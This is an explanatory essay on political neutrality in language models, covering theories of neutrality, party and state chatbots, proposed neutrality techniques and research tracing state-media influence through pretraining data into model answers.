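# Political neutrality in general-purpose language models, and models tuned to one ideology

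## What does it mean to call a language model neutral, ideological or authoritarian?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, which it learns to do by training on a huge collection of documents. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer general-purpose models, which handle many unrelated tasks, from cooking to law. People also ask these models political questions, and they disagree about whether the answers favour one side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Its opposite is slant, a systematic tendency to favour some political views, whether or not anyone intended it. Some developers deliberately build one-ideology models, whose answers come from a single political doctrine.

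A general-purpose assistant asked whether the United States needs stricter gun laws could argue for them, argue against them, or give a short paragraph from each side and close by saying that reasonable people disagree. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares all three kinds of response, written by a model on 20 contested American issues including gun control, with the default answers of five well-known models. Fisher and colleagues describe two other options, which are refusing outright and avoiding the question by giving a related response that doesn't answer it. In their example of avoidance, a model responds to a question about the school budget with the ages of schoolchildren. The choice matters because, as Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) notes, AI-generated messages can influence people's attitudes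 to gun control.

A political party could build a chatbot that speaks for it and also gives out recipes. Parties already run chatbots of this general kind. Bermuda's Progressive Labour Party released one in February 2025, and a party spokesperson told Bernews, in *PLP Releases AI Policy Chatbot* (2025), that it was trained on the party's accomplishments and platform. The youth wing of Tanzania's ruling party, CCM, launched one before an October election to give instant information on the party's manifesto, according to The Citizen's *CCM's youth wing launches AI chatbot ahead of October polls*.

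The closest real counterpart to the recipes is a chatbot version of Mark Sewards, a British Labour member of parliament, which he put online in August 2025. A journalist spent an hour with it for PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP And It Got A Bit Weird* (2025). Its answers on policy mostly followed Labour's line. It also wrote a haiku about Nigel Farage and a dating profile for Sewards, and offered to help the user write an apology letter for forgetting their mother's birthday. Sewards said afterwards that he would tighten its limits.

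States have built such systems too. The Independent reported in *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* that China's cyberspace academy had announced a chatbot with seven databases of training material, one of them on Xi Jinping Thought, the doctrine of the country's president. The chatbot can also write reports, summarise documents and translate between Chinese and English, according to Engadget's *Sure, why not*.

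These cases raise three questions. Can the general-purpose assistant be neutral about gun control? Is the party's chatbot a manifesto in conversational form, or does it deserve the word "authoritarian"? And do the recipes matter to that judgement, or only the chatbot's primary use, meaning what it is mainly made for or judged by? The answers depend on words that people use in several senses.

### Where politics enters a model

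A political lean can enter a model at four places, and it helps to know which one a critic has in mind.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. If the collection contains more or better writing from one political side, the model learns from that imbalance even when nobody chose it. Developers can also choose documents for their politics, as the Chinese academy did when it included Xi Jinping Thought.

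The next step is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how it behaves. Often, people also rate sample responses, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Fisher and colleagues point out that these raters may be biased, often unintentionally. Fine-tuning is also a cheap way to adapt an existing model to a doctrine. The makers of Satoshi 7B, a small model for Bitcoin enthusiasts, started from freely available models and fine-tuned them on questions and answers about Bitcoin, Austrian economics (a free-market school) and "non-woke political perspectives", according to No BS Bitcoin's *Satoshi 7B*.

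The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Changing it requires no training, so an operator can quickly alter a chatbot's politics. In July 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, complained that its answers had moved to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that one expert traced the shift to new instructions in the system prompt, which told Grok to assume that some media information is biased.

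An output filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks each response or question and blocks or replaces anything flagged by a list of terms or a trained classifier. OpenAI and Meta both offer such filters for safety. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues knew of none designed to detect political bias, but a filter can block political topics with only a list of forbidden names or events.

The four places differ in who controls them and how long their influence lasts. Someone who downloads a model's files gets the results of pretraining and fine-tuning, but the company's system prompt and filters remain on its servers. The same model can therefore give different political answers in two products. Hard-coding a political line means deliberately fixing it in any of these places, by choosing the pretraining data, fine-tuning the model, writing a system prompt or adding a filter.

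### Neutrality of intent, of treatment and of effect

Political philosophers studied neutrality long before chatbots existed, mostly by asking when a state is neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) describes a state that adopts a policy with certain intentions and can expect it to have certain effects. We can look for neutrality in the intentions, the policy or the effects. The same distinction applies to a developer who, with some intention, gives a model a behaviour that affects its users.

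On the first view, a state is neutral if it does not aim to make one way of life more successful than another and does not base its policy on a judgement that one is better. Patten objects that this test is too permissive. Legislators might establish a national church because a link with the majority's religion would strengthen the state's authority, without having any opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. The policy would count as neutral even though it gave the state an official religion. Similarly, a developer could meet the test while tuning a model to the majority's politics, if its only aim were to sell more subscriptions.

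Under President Donald Trump's 2025 executive order on which language models federal agencies may buy, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, neutrality depends largely on the developer's intent. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, except for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A partisan answer to a partisan request is therefore acceptable. This standard is hard to apply because, as Fisher and colleagues note about neutrality in general, outsiders cannot fully know what a decision-maker intended.

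A state achieves neutrality of effect if its policies leave rival ways of life equally successful relative to some baseline, or if it compensates for the difference. Patten distinguishes two measures of success: how many followers a way of life has and how easy it is to pursue. He objects that almost no policy meets this standard. Even freedom of speech and religion puts dull or unpopular creeds at a disadvantage, since they would keep more members if people could not leave.

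Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, compares how the state treats rival ways of life, whatever the effects. Suppose a local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport, so softball and cricket players have the same right to book it. If hundreds of people want softball and only a handful want cricket, the softball players will get their games and the cricketers may never raise two teams, but the authority has still treated both groups equally. By contrast, a tax of 15% on the goods that one way of life needs and 25% on the goods of a rival would not be neutral in this sense, even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

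For a language model, equal treatment largely means even-handedness, that is, giving opposed requests or views equal help, depth and respect. A user who wants an essay for stricter gun laws and a user who wants one against them should both get a competent essay. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) quotes Anthropic's wish for its model, Claude, to be "unbiased and even-handed in its approach" to political and social topics. The paper itself tests a different kind of neutrality, towards the company that made the model, using controversies about AI developers.

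Patten lists three ways for a state to treat people equally, and each has a rough parallel in a chatbot. The state can stay out of an area, as a chatbot does if it refuses every question about gun policy. It can provide something nearly everyone needs, such as a fire service, as a chatbot does if it accurately describes current gun laws. Or it can help each group in its own way, such as by building a skate park for some residents and squash courts for others, as a chatbot does if it writes whichever essay the user wants. The first method works only if the operator applies it to everyone. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model that refuses one side's requests and fulfils the other's is biased as a system, even if each refusal looks harmless.

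Stray and colleagues define neutrality by a response's effect, which they measure as approval from each side of an issue. For a prompt *x* and a possible response *y*, let *s₁(x, y)* be one side's approval of the response, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s₂(x, y)* the other side's. Some responses could be replaced with another that one side likes more and the other likes no less. The rest form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |*s₁* − *s₂*|. They call this response the point of maximum equal approval.

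An invented example shows why both steps are necessary. Suppose supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws both rate a two-sided answer 0.7 and a vague answer 0.4, while supporters rate a one-sided answer 0.9 and opponents rate it 0.3. The first step removes the vague answer, even though its gap is zero, because both groups prefer the two-sided one. The one-sided answer passes that step because no other answer gets 0.9 from supporters, but the second step rejects it because its gap is 0.6. That leaves the two-sided answer as the neutral one. A response that both groups like equally could still move more readers towards one side's opinion, and someone who cares about persuasion would not call that neutral.

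The gun question shows that a model can have one of the three kinds of neutrality without the others. A developer with no wish to help either side might tune a model to give each side one paragraph of the same length and quality. Intent and treatment would then be neutral, but Stray and colleagues observe that the two sides may still not approve equally, because one side may distrust AI more in general or feel that the model picked weaker arguments for its position. A developer who wants a partisan model may also fail to get one that favors its side. The social media company Gab built its model Arya, in its own words, "with Christian values and conservative principles". The Decoder reports that in a Washington Post test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

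Neutrality is not the right standard for every product. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI made for advocacy, and claim only that the public needs some widely used models that people on all sides trust. People don't expect a party's chatbot to make its opponents' case. Any objection to such a chatbot has to rest on something other than its lack of balance, and critics often call it "authoritarian".

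### Three senses of "authoritarian"

Scholars use "authoritarian" in two different ways, as Glasius (2018) explains in *Taking off the blinkers*. In comparative politics it describes a regime that does not hold periodic free and fair elections, and in personality psychology it describes people who hold a certain cluster of attitudes. A chatbot is neither a regime nor a person, so the word needs some adjustment before it can describe one. It helps to distinguish three senses.

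In one sense, a language model is authoritarian if its output endorses authoritarian values. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a set of tests for this tendency, uses the psychologist Bob Altemeyer's concept of right-wing authoritarianism, which has three parts. Authoritarian aggression is support for harming people when the proper authorities approve. Authoritarian submission is acceptance of authority and compliance with it. Conventionalism is a strong commitment to traditional social norms. Despite its name, the concept does not measure party-political conservatism, and a model could favour low taxes without scoring on any of the three. In one test, the model rates its agreement with survey statements, such as one that puts law and order ahead of more civil rights. In another, it writes freely on a political topic, and the response counts as authoritarian only if it expresses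 one of the three parts without enough criticism. A history essay that describes a dictator's ideas and weighs them critically would not count.

In another sense, the model helps someone control what others may read or say. Glasius's definition is the most useful here because she designed it to apply below and beyond the level of the state. She defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of actions in an organised setting that sabotages accountability to the people over whom a political actor has control, by cutting off their access to information, their voice, or both. A single political lie doesn't qualify because it isn't a pattern. Discrimination and corruption do harm, but they are authoritarian practices only if they also block information or speech. One of her examples is the Hungarian media law of 2010, which gave a government-controlled board the power to impose crippling fines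 on broadcasters. The board did not formally censor anyone, but the threat of fines was enough to chill the press.

*Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere Prologue* (2018) distinguishes illiberal practices, which infringe a person's autonomy and dignity and are therefore a human rights problem, from authoritarian practices, which threaten the democratic process. An operator who secretly kept a file on each user's political questions would be engaging in an illiberal practice. If the operator also used a filter to keep news of a minister's misconduct from the public, that would come under Glasius's definition of authoritarian practices, provided the operator had control over the people concerned.

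In the remaining sense, a model would be authoritarian because of its design if people could run it, or keep it to its political line, only under concentrated control. Some technologies may need a rigid central authority to work, as Winner (1986) argued of the atom bomb in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*

Satoshi 7B shows that a model can be ideological without being authoritarian in all of these senses. Its makers, Spirit of Satoshi, openly state in *Satoshi 7B* that it has an "Austro-libertarian" bias. Its entry on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. The design needs no central controller, and the release gives its makers no control over what anyone else reads. Its output would need testing to see whether it endorses authoritarian values. Libertarian doctrine conflicts with submission to the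 state, but a libertarian text can still favour conventional social norms.

If a government blocked every other chatbot, required schools to use Satoshi 7B and filtered out criticism of ministers, the arrangement would be authoritarian in the sense of control, even though the answers would still praise free markets and a small state. If a hobbyist fine-tuned a small model at home to praise obedience and harsh punishment for dissenters, it would voice authoritarian values without controlling anybody. Control also doesn't require a doctrine, since a general-purpose assistant with even-handed answers on gun laws would still be a means of control if the only operator in a country filtered out every report of a protest.

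## Is there a neutral position for a model to take?

A developer who wants a general-purpose assistant to be neutral about gun laws needs to know what a neutral answer would look like. Fisher and colleagues argue that no answer can be perfectly neutral, for four theoretical reasons and because current methods of building models rule it out. Some of these reasons prove much more than others.

### The case that neutrality is impossible

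One reason to doubt that a neutral position exists is that anyone who asks a model to be neutral between political views already favours tolerance and civility, which some political doctrines reject. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) takes this further with the legal scholar Michael Perry's argument that neutral politics competes with other ideas of politics, such as theocratic and Stalinist ones, so any case for it has to side against them.

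This proves that nobody can be neutral about whether neutrality is good, but not that every answer on gun laws must lean. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people can adopt it for reasons that are not neutral. In his example, the United States stays neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden, which has stayed out of it. The motive is partial to Sweden, but the United States still acts neutrally towards Denmark and Norway.

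This defence limits who can claim neutral treatment. Patten bases neutrality on a fair opportunity for everyone to live by their own ideas, so people whose doctrine denies that opportunity to others would contradict themselves by demanding it for their doctrine. A model built on the same reasoning could be neutral between supporters and opponents of a handgun licence, but not between people who want to argue about the licence and people who want to jail the other side.

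Fisher and colleagues also argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position too. Iwasa gives a numerical example. Suppose two people want different amounts of something the state provides, −4 and 6 on an arbitrary scale. The state can supply 1, which is 5 away from both. If a third person wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours that person, and no number is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. The three distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal in proportion, but the largest gap between them would grow from 5 to 10.

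The arithmetic is a reason to doubt that a model is balanced if it takes the moderate position on every issue. But the state in Iwasa's example has to supply one amount, while a written answer can describe the views at −4, 1 and 6 together. The difficulty is then choosing which views to include and how much space to give each.

Silence doesn't solve the problem either, according to Fisher and colleagues, because inaction favours the stronger side. Iwasa traces this argument to the philosopher Joseph Raz and quotes two examples from his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In one, which Raz took from Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to intervene in a quarrel. The older and stronger child wins whether the father refuses or helps both equally. In the other, Uruguay had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something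 useful to both countries that only one of them lacked. If withholding it hinders the country that lacks it, Uruguay must start supplying it to be neutral. Yet most people would say that starting to supply one side in the middle of a war breaks neutrality.

Raz concluded that neutrality depends on a baseline, the situation against which people judge help and hindrance, and that we have no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the others. Wojciech Sadurski replied that, in a war, the warring parties' expectations about their suppliers determine the baseline. Iwasa answered that expectations can differ even in the same circumstances.

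The same uncertainty applies to a model that refuses all questions about gun laws. The refusal changes nothing compared with a world without the model, but it leaves the side with more money and airtime ahead compared with a contest in which both sides have an equal chance to be heard. The argument therefore proves that no response has neutral effects against every baseline, but not that a blanket refusal treats the two sides unequally. Raz himself used the quarrelling children to show that the father may be neutral and still be unfair to the weaker child.

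The remaining theoretical reason, from Fisher and colleagues, is that people often cannot determine whether an attempt at neutrality has succeeded, because nobody can be sure of an action's consequences or the intent behind it. This shows only that neutrality is hard to verify, since a model could be neutral without anyone being able to confirm it. The argument also leaves out neutrality of treatment, which outsiders can check more easily by sending a model matched requests from opposite sides and comparing the help it gives.

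The technical objections also do not prove that neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues point to biased data and raters, and to randomness in text generation, which means a model that is neutral on average may still give a slanted answer on a particular occasion. But they describe the complete removal of bias as an unsolved research challenge, which is a claim about present methods.

### Neutrality by degrees

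Even if no model can be perfectly neutral, some may come closer than others. Fisher and colleagues take this idea from Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". For example, a father who gives one child slightly more help than the other is less partial than one who helps only his favourite.

Citing Raz in support is awkward, however, because Iwasa reads him as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality. The two positions are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only relative to a baseline. We can say which of two models is closer to neutral only after choosing a baseline, such as equal help for matched requests, and comparing how far each departs from it. Users therefore learn little from a developer's announcement that a new model is more neutral than the old one unless they know the baseline.

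In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) asks how people with irreconcilable religions and philosophies, which he calls comprehensive doctrines, can support the same constitutional democracy. One meaning of neutrality, in a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, is neutrality of aim, where the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine rather than another". Rawls thought his own theory of justice was neutral in this sense, but he did not claim that its effects would be neutral.

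A developer who followed Rawls would promise not to build a model to advance one doctrine, but would promise nothing about how many users each doctrine wins or loses. The arguments about the centre and about silence don't defeat this promise, because they concern an answer's position and effects rather than the developer's aim. However, the promise is hard to check, and as Patten's example of an established church showed, it also allows very unequal treatment.

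Rawls also thinks a democracy has to accommodate a doctrine as reasonable only if it does not reject the essentials of constitutional democracy, and he calls autocratic doctrines "politically unreasonable". But he holds that the same principles of justice settle how far a society should tolerate both reasonable and unreasonable doctrines. A developer could make a similar distinction by having the model leave the case for dictatorship out of a list of reasonable views on electoral reform but still explain that case to a student who asks.

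### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality, which apply to a single response (the output level), all the responses of one system (the system level) or all the systems in use (the ecosystem level). In their notation, *M* is a system, *x* is the user's input and *M(x)* is the output. They rate each technique on whether it gives users helpful information (utility), avoids harm (safety), is easy to interpret (clarity), treats viewpoints impartially (fairness) and leaves users in control (user agency). The last column of the table lists the qualities each technique lacks in their ratings.

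| Level | Technique | Condition | In words | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | *M(x)* = ∅ | The response has no content | Utility, user agency |
| Output | Avoidance | dist(*M(x)*, {*y\**}) > *k* | The response differs in meaning from a direct answer *y\** by more than a chosen amount *k* | Clarity, user agency |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | *M(x)* = {*y₁*, …, *yₘ*} | The response contains all *m* reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
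| Output | Output transparency | *M(x)* = {*yᵢ*, *b(i)*} | The response has bias *i* and includes a description of it | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | *M(x ∣ K)* ≈ *M(x ∣ L)* | Responses stay similar when details about the user or topic change from *K* to *L* | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | for every user *Uⱼ*, use *Mⱼ* | Each user gets a model that shares their bias *j* | Safety, fairness |
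| System | System transparency | *Mᵢ* with *B(i)* | A system with bias *i* comes with a description of it | Safety, fairness |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Var({*M₁(x)*, …, *Mₙ(x)*}) > *k* | The answers of *n* systems vary by more than a chosen amount *k* | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality has the best ratings, but its formula is easy to satisfy. A model that praised the same party to everyone would meet the condition, because its answers wouldn't vary with the user. Fisher and colleagues accept that a uniform system may still give biased individual responses. The condition is useful for detecting answers that change with the user. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who asked models which country the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. The answer depended on whether she asked in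 Armenian or Azerbaijani.

Under reflective neutrality, a model reflects each user's views back to them, much as a therapist may repeat a patient's thought without judging it. A gun owner and a gun-control campaigner would each get a model that shares their opinion. Fisher and colleagues warn that this may reinforce people's biases and reduce their contact with opposing views. Such a model also seems neutral only in the sense that it leaves no party out.

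Transparency makes the bias visible without reducing it. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would show a system's leanings on topics such as economic and social issues, along with facts about its training data and the people who built and tested it. Because biases differ between regions, they want separate labels for different countries and languages. The makers of Satoshi 7B already meet the basic condition by declaring its Austro-libertarian bias, and a party's chatbot would meet it by naming the party. The label helps users choose a model, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias.

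A one-ideology model can even help neutrality across the whole ecosystem of models. The argument comes from the "marketplace of ideas", which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1919. Individual newspapers, for example, may be biased as long as readers can compare many of them. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues thought that no such ecosystem of models yet existed, since most models leaned liberal. Variance in the models' slants is a crude measure of this diversity, because nine similar models and one extreme opponent could pass a variance threshold and still leave most users with the same slant. Stray objects that no designer can define the correct stance on every issue in every country, so widely used systems still need good default answers.

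### One gun-law question, three responses

If a user asks whether their state should require a licence to buy a handgun, a model that refuses political questions replies that it doesn't discuss gun policy. The user can't mistake this for an opinion, and the model gives neither side an argument. But the user learns nothing, not even whether the state already requires a licence. A badly set filter might also block someone who only wants to know how to apply for one. Fisher and colleagues give a more serious case, in which refusals keep members of a minority group from learning their rights.

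A model that uses avoidance might explain that a handgun licence is a permit that buyers get from a public authority, which is true and related to the question but doesn't answer it. The threshold *k* controls how far the response must stay from a direct answer. With a higher value, the model is less likely to express an opinion by accident but more likely to confuse the user. Factual statements can also suggest an opinion. If the model adds that the state doesn't currently require a licence, some readers may take this as approval of the current law. Fisher and colleagues make the same point with a budget example, in which saying that schools currently get 30% may sound like an endorsement of that figure.

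Under reasonable pluralism, the model would set out the main positions. Supporters of a gun licence argue that it would give the authorities another chance to stop dangerous buyers. Opponents argue that it would burden law-abiding people and restrict a constitutional right, while criminals would get guns in other ways. Others would accept a licence only if it were cheap and quick to get.

This version helps the user think through the issue, but it is longer and makes no recommendation. The writer also made political choices by leaving out people who want to ban handguns and people who oppose all gun regulation. Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague, so his theory doesn't specify which views count as reasonable.

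Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree, a sequence of questions that leads a developer to an output-level technique suited to the wording of the request. If the user asks for an essay in favour of the licence, the essay has to take a side, and output transparency would mean writing it and labelling it as one-sided. A question such as "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, so the tree leads to partial information or avoidance.

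### An answer that both sides approve

Under reasonable pluralism, the developer decides whether each side has had a fair hearing. Stray proposes asking people on each side instead. As many as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same for both. Stray and colleagues later developed this standard into maximum equal approval, which they expressed as a formula.

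Survey respondents judge whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it, so political opponents can approve the same text. Stray takes the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the main participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately.

The figures below are invented. They show how many supporters and opponents of the handgun licence might approve of five possible answers.

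| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the licence, with one line on objections | 85% | 20% |
| Argument against it, with one line on benefits | 25% | 80% |
| Vague remarks about a complex issue | 35% | 35% |
| Short summary of both cases | 60% | 60% |
| Fuller summary of both cases | 66% | 62% |

The one-sided answers and the vague one fail for the same reasons as in the earlier gun-law example. Choosing between the two summaries is harder. If the percentages must match exactly, the short summary is the right choice, even though the fuller one has more approval from both sides. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which would favour the fuller summary. The later formula removes this ambiguity. Its first step rules out the short summary because both sides prefer the fuller one, which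 is then chosen with a gap of four points.

Even the best answers may get low approval on the most divided issues. Stray refers to the hostile media effect, in which people on both sides of a heated dispute see even careful, balanced reporting as biased. He supposes that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side. He bases his standard on people's equal dignity and doesn't claim that all their opinions have equal merit.

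The method also depends on who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, without requiring the groups to be the same size. He thinks a practical test may have room for only three to five groups. Someone could exploit the popularity criterion by filling the training data with a fringe position so that it looks widely held. A group could also withhold approval from every text except its own propaganda. If only 5% of that group ever approved of anything else, an answer with exactly equal approval would have to be one that 95% of the other side rejected too.

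### Why a neutral model should still change minds

Requiring a model to leave everyone's political opinions unchanged comes close to the most demanding kind of neutrality of effect, under which the state must not even influence how many followers each way of life has. Sadurski thought that standard was impossible for a liberal state to meet, and unnecessary.

Developers could train a model to have little effect on how people intend to vote. Stray describes an early-2024 experiment by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues in which conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The shift was up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could repeat the experiment many times and train the model to reduce the shift until it was close to zero.

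But this signal penalises every change of mind, whatever the cause. Suppose a user supports the handgun licence only because he believes that licensed gun dealers don't check buyers' backgrounds. Federal law generally requires those checks, and learning this might end his support. The training would therefore favour responses that hid or denied this fact. Stray compares this with a known problem in robotics. If engineers penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings, they give it an incentive to prevent changes caused by other people or by nature.

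Stray does not treat a shift towards one candidate as sufficient evidence of bias. People should be persuaded by better facts and arguments, not by manipulation such as leaving out key information or perspectives. Maximum equal approval permits persuasion as long as both sides regard the presentation as fair.

### When one side rejects the facts

Equal treatment can mislead when a dispute is about facts. False balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", presents a less credible view as though it were equally valid. They add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints. If so, a model that gives each viewpoint equal room may have to rely on worse sources for one of them, including misinformation.

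Stray's standard of equal approval can select an inaccurate answer. Suppose 90% of one side and 25% of the other approve of a plain statement that human activity is warming the climate, while 50% of each side approve of an answer that calls the science unsettled. The standard would select the second answer. Stray argues that people who value accuracy will not approve of an answer that omits important evidence, so the winning answer is likely to be rigorous. But this holds only if both sides value accuracy and broadly agree about what the evidence is, and people on opposite sides of a dispute over settled facts often don't.

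A better approach is to rule out inaccurate answers before comparing approval of the rest. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a later research proposal, makes truthfulness the first of three goals, ahead of avoiding manipulation and earning trust across political divisions. It also separates factual questions with a strong consensus from questions about values, and treats policy questions as a mixture of the two.

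Whether the handgun licence would reduce shootings is a question for research, and a model should report the findings and their uncertainty, whichever side they help. Whether a given reduction would justify the burden on buyers is a question about values, so a model should present each side's arguments. An accurate answer can still be slanted because, as Stray points out, a writer can mislead people with true statements by omitting facts or choosing convenient examples. For instance, an answer could report every study of shootings but never mention the burden on buyers.

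Models can also present disagreement where their developers would want a plain answer. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and turned them into questions that they thought needed no balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%. These questions are about values, so Fisher and colleagues treated some values as settled too. A developer therefore has to decide which questions are settled, as well as separate facts from values.

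Someone has to draw both lines, and every candidate has a weakness. Under Stray's test of significance, a movement that grows large enough can reopen a settled question by rejecting the answer. He suggests that a model needn't normally argue for a flat earth, but should include the best arguments for it when the user believes the earth is flat, in the hope that the user will find the case for a round earth more convincing. The answer then depends on who is asking, which is incompatible with uniform neutrality. Experts would give more stable answers, but people who distrust those experts would see the answers as partisan. In practice, developers draw the lines by writing guidelines and choosing raters. Fisher and colleagues observe that choosing who sets the criteria for measuring bias is itself political.

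A developer who has a model give a balanced overview whenever a question is debated can go wrong, as the case of slavery shows. In their decision tree, Fisher and colleagues use "Should we have slavery?" as an example of a question with little or no debate, so it doesn't call for a balanced overview. The same rule would have called for one in the United States in 1858, when Stephen Douglas argued against Abraham Lincoln that national policy should stay neutral on the morality of slavery because Americans disagreed about it. Sandel (1994) uses Douglas as a test case in *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's book, and asks how Rawls's approach could oppose slavery without presupposing a comprehensive moral view.

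## Where does a slant come from when nobody intends one?

A model can pick up a political slant that nobody chose from its pretraining text, its raters or fine-tuning that had no political aim. A developer can also make a political choice deliberately and defend it, for example by treating slavery as a settled question and handgun licensing as an open one. Researchers disagree about how much each source of unintended slant contributes, partly because the companies behind the most popular models don't publish their training data.

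### State media in the pretraining text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace a slant from the web into a model's answers. Five of its six studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers then print. Waight and colleagues collected about 530,000 of these articles and added about 200,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They called the combined set state-coordinated media.

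They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for pretraining, for Chinese documents that shared long runs of words with this set. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese portion and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded official sites would still take in most of this writing.

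CulturaX is open, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what they train on, so Waight and colleagues tested the companies' models for memorised text. They took 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest almost exactly. Five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases this way, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the ordinary Chinese web. The phrases were therefore probably in the models' training data, but this doesn't show whether they changed the models' political answers.

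The training experiment is the only one of the six studies that tests cause and effect directly. Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13b, a freely available model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate versions on scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or general web text, all in Chinese. They then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese. They used another model to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

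After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time. The other two sets pushed the model in the same direction, but less strongly, so the effect was not simply due to reading more Chinese or more news. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that "China is a democratic country", while the version trained on general web text still called it an autocratic state.

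The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. The scripted news came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to counterbalance the articles. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model, but it doesn't measure how far such news has shifted ChatGPT.

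State media from other countries are in the training data too. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, another open collection of web text. The share of English state-media pages from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharpest recent rise began in late 2024, when independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web text and most controlled outlets did not. A publisher that blocks these programs only to protect its articles can therefore make the remaining text more favourable to governments.

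State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The 93% also depends on Li and colleagues' use of 2025 labels for every year, which count the US government's own foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media are likely to have more influence in languages with little text on the web. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets.

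### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media mainly affect answers in Chinese, a commercial model's answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language had been used. The research assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8%, about chance, for questions on other subjects.

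They then repeated the test on more models, with a language model as the judge. It rated the Chinese version more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

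These tests show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not why. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their country for reasons unrelated to the Publicity Department. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on the studies taken together.

The remaining study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often a model's answers in the local language favoured those in power, compared with its answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, but two checks make some other explanations less likely. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself, and it persisted when the local-language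 answers were compared with answers in Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

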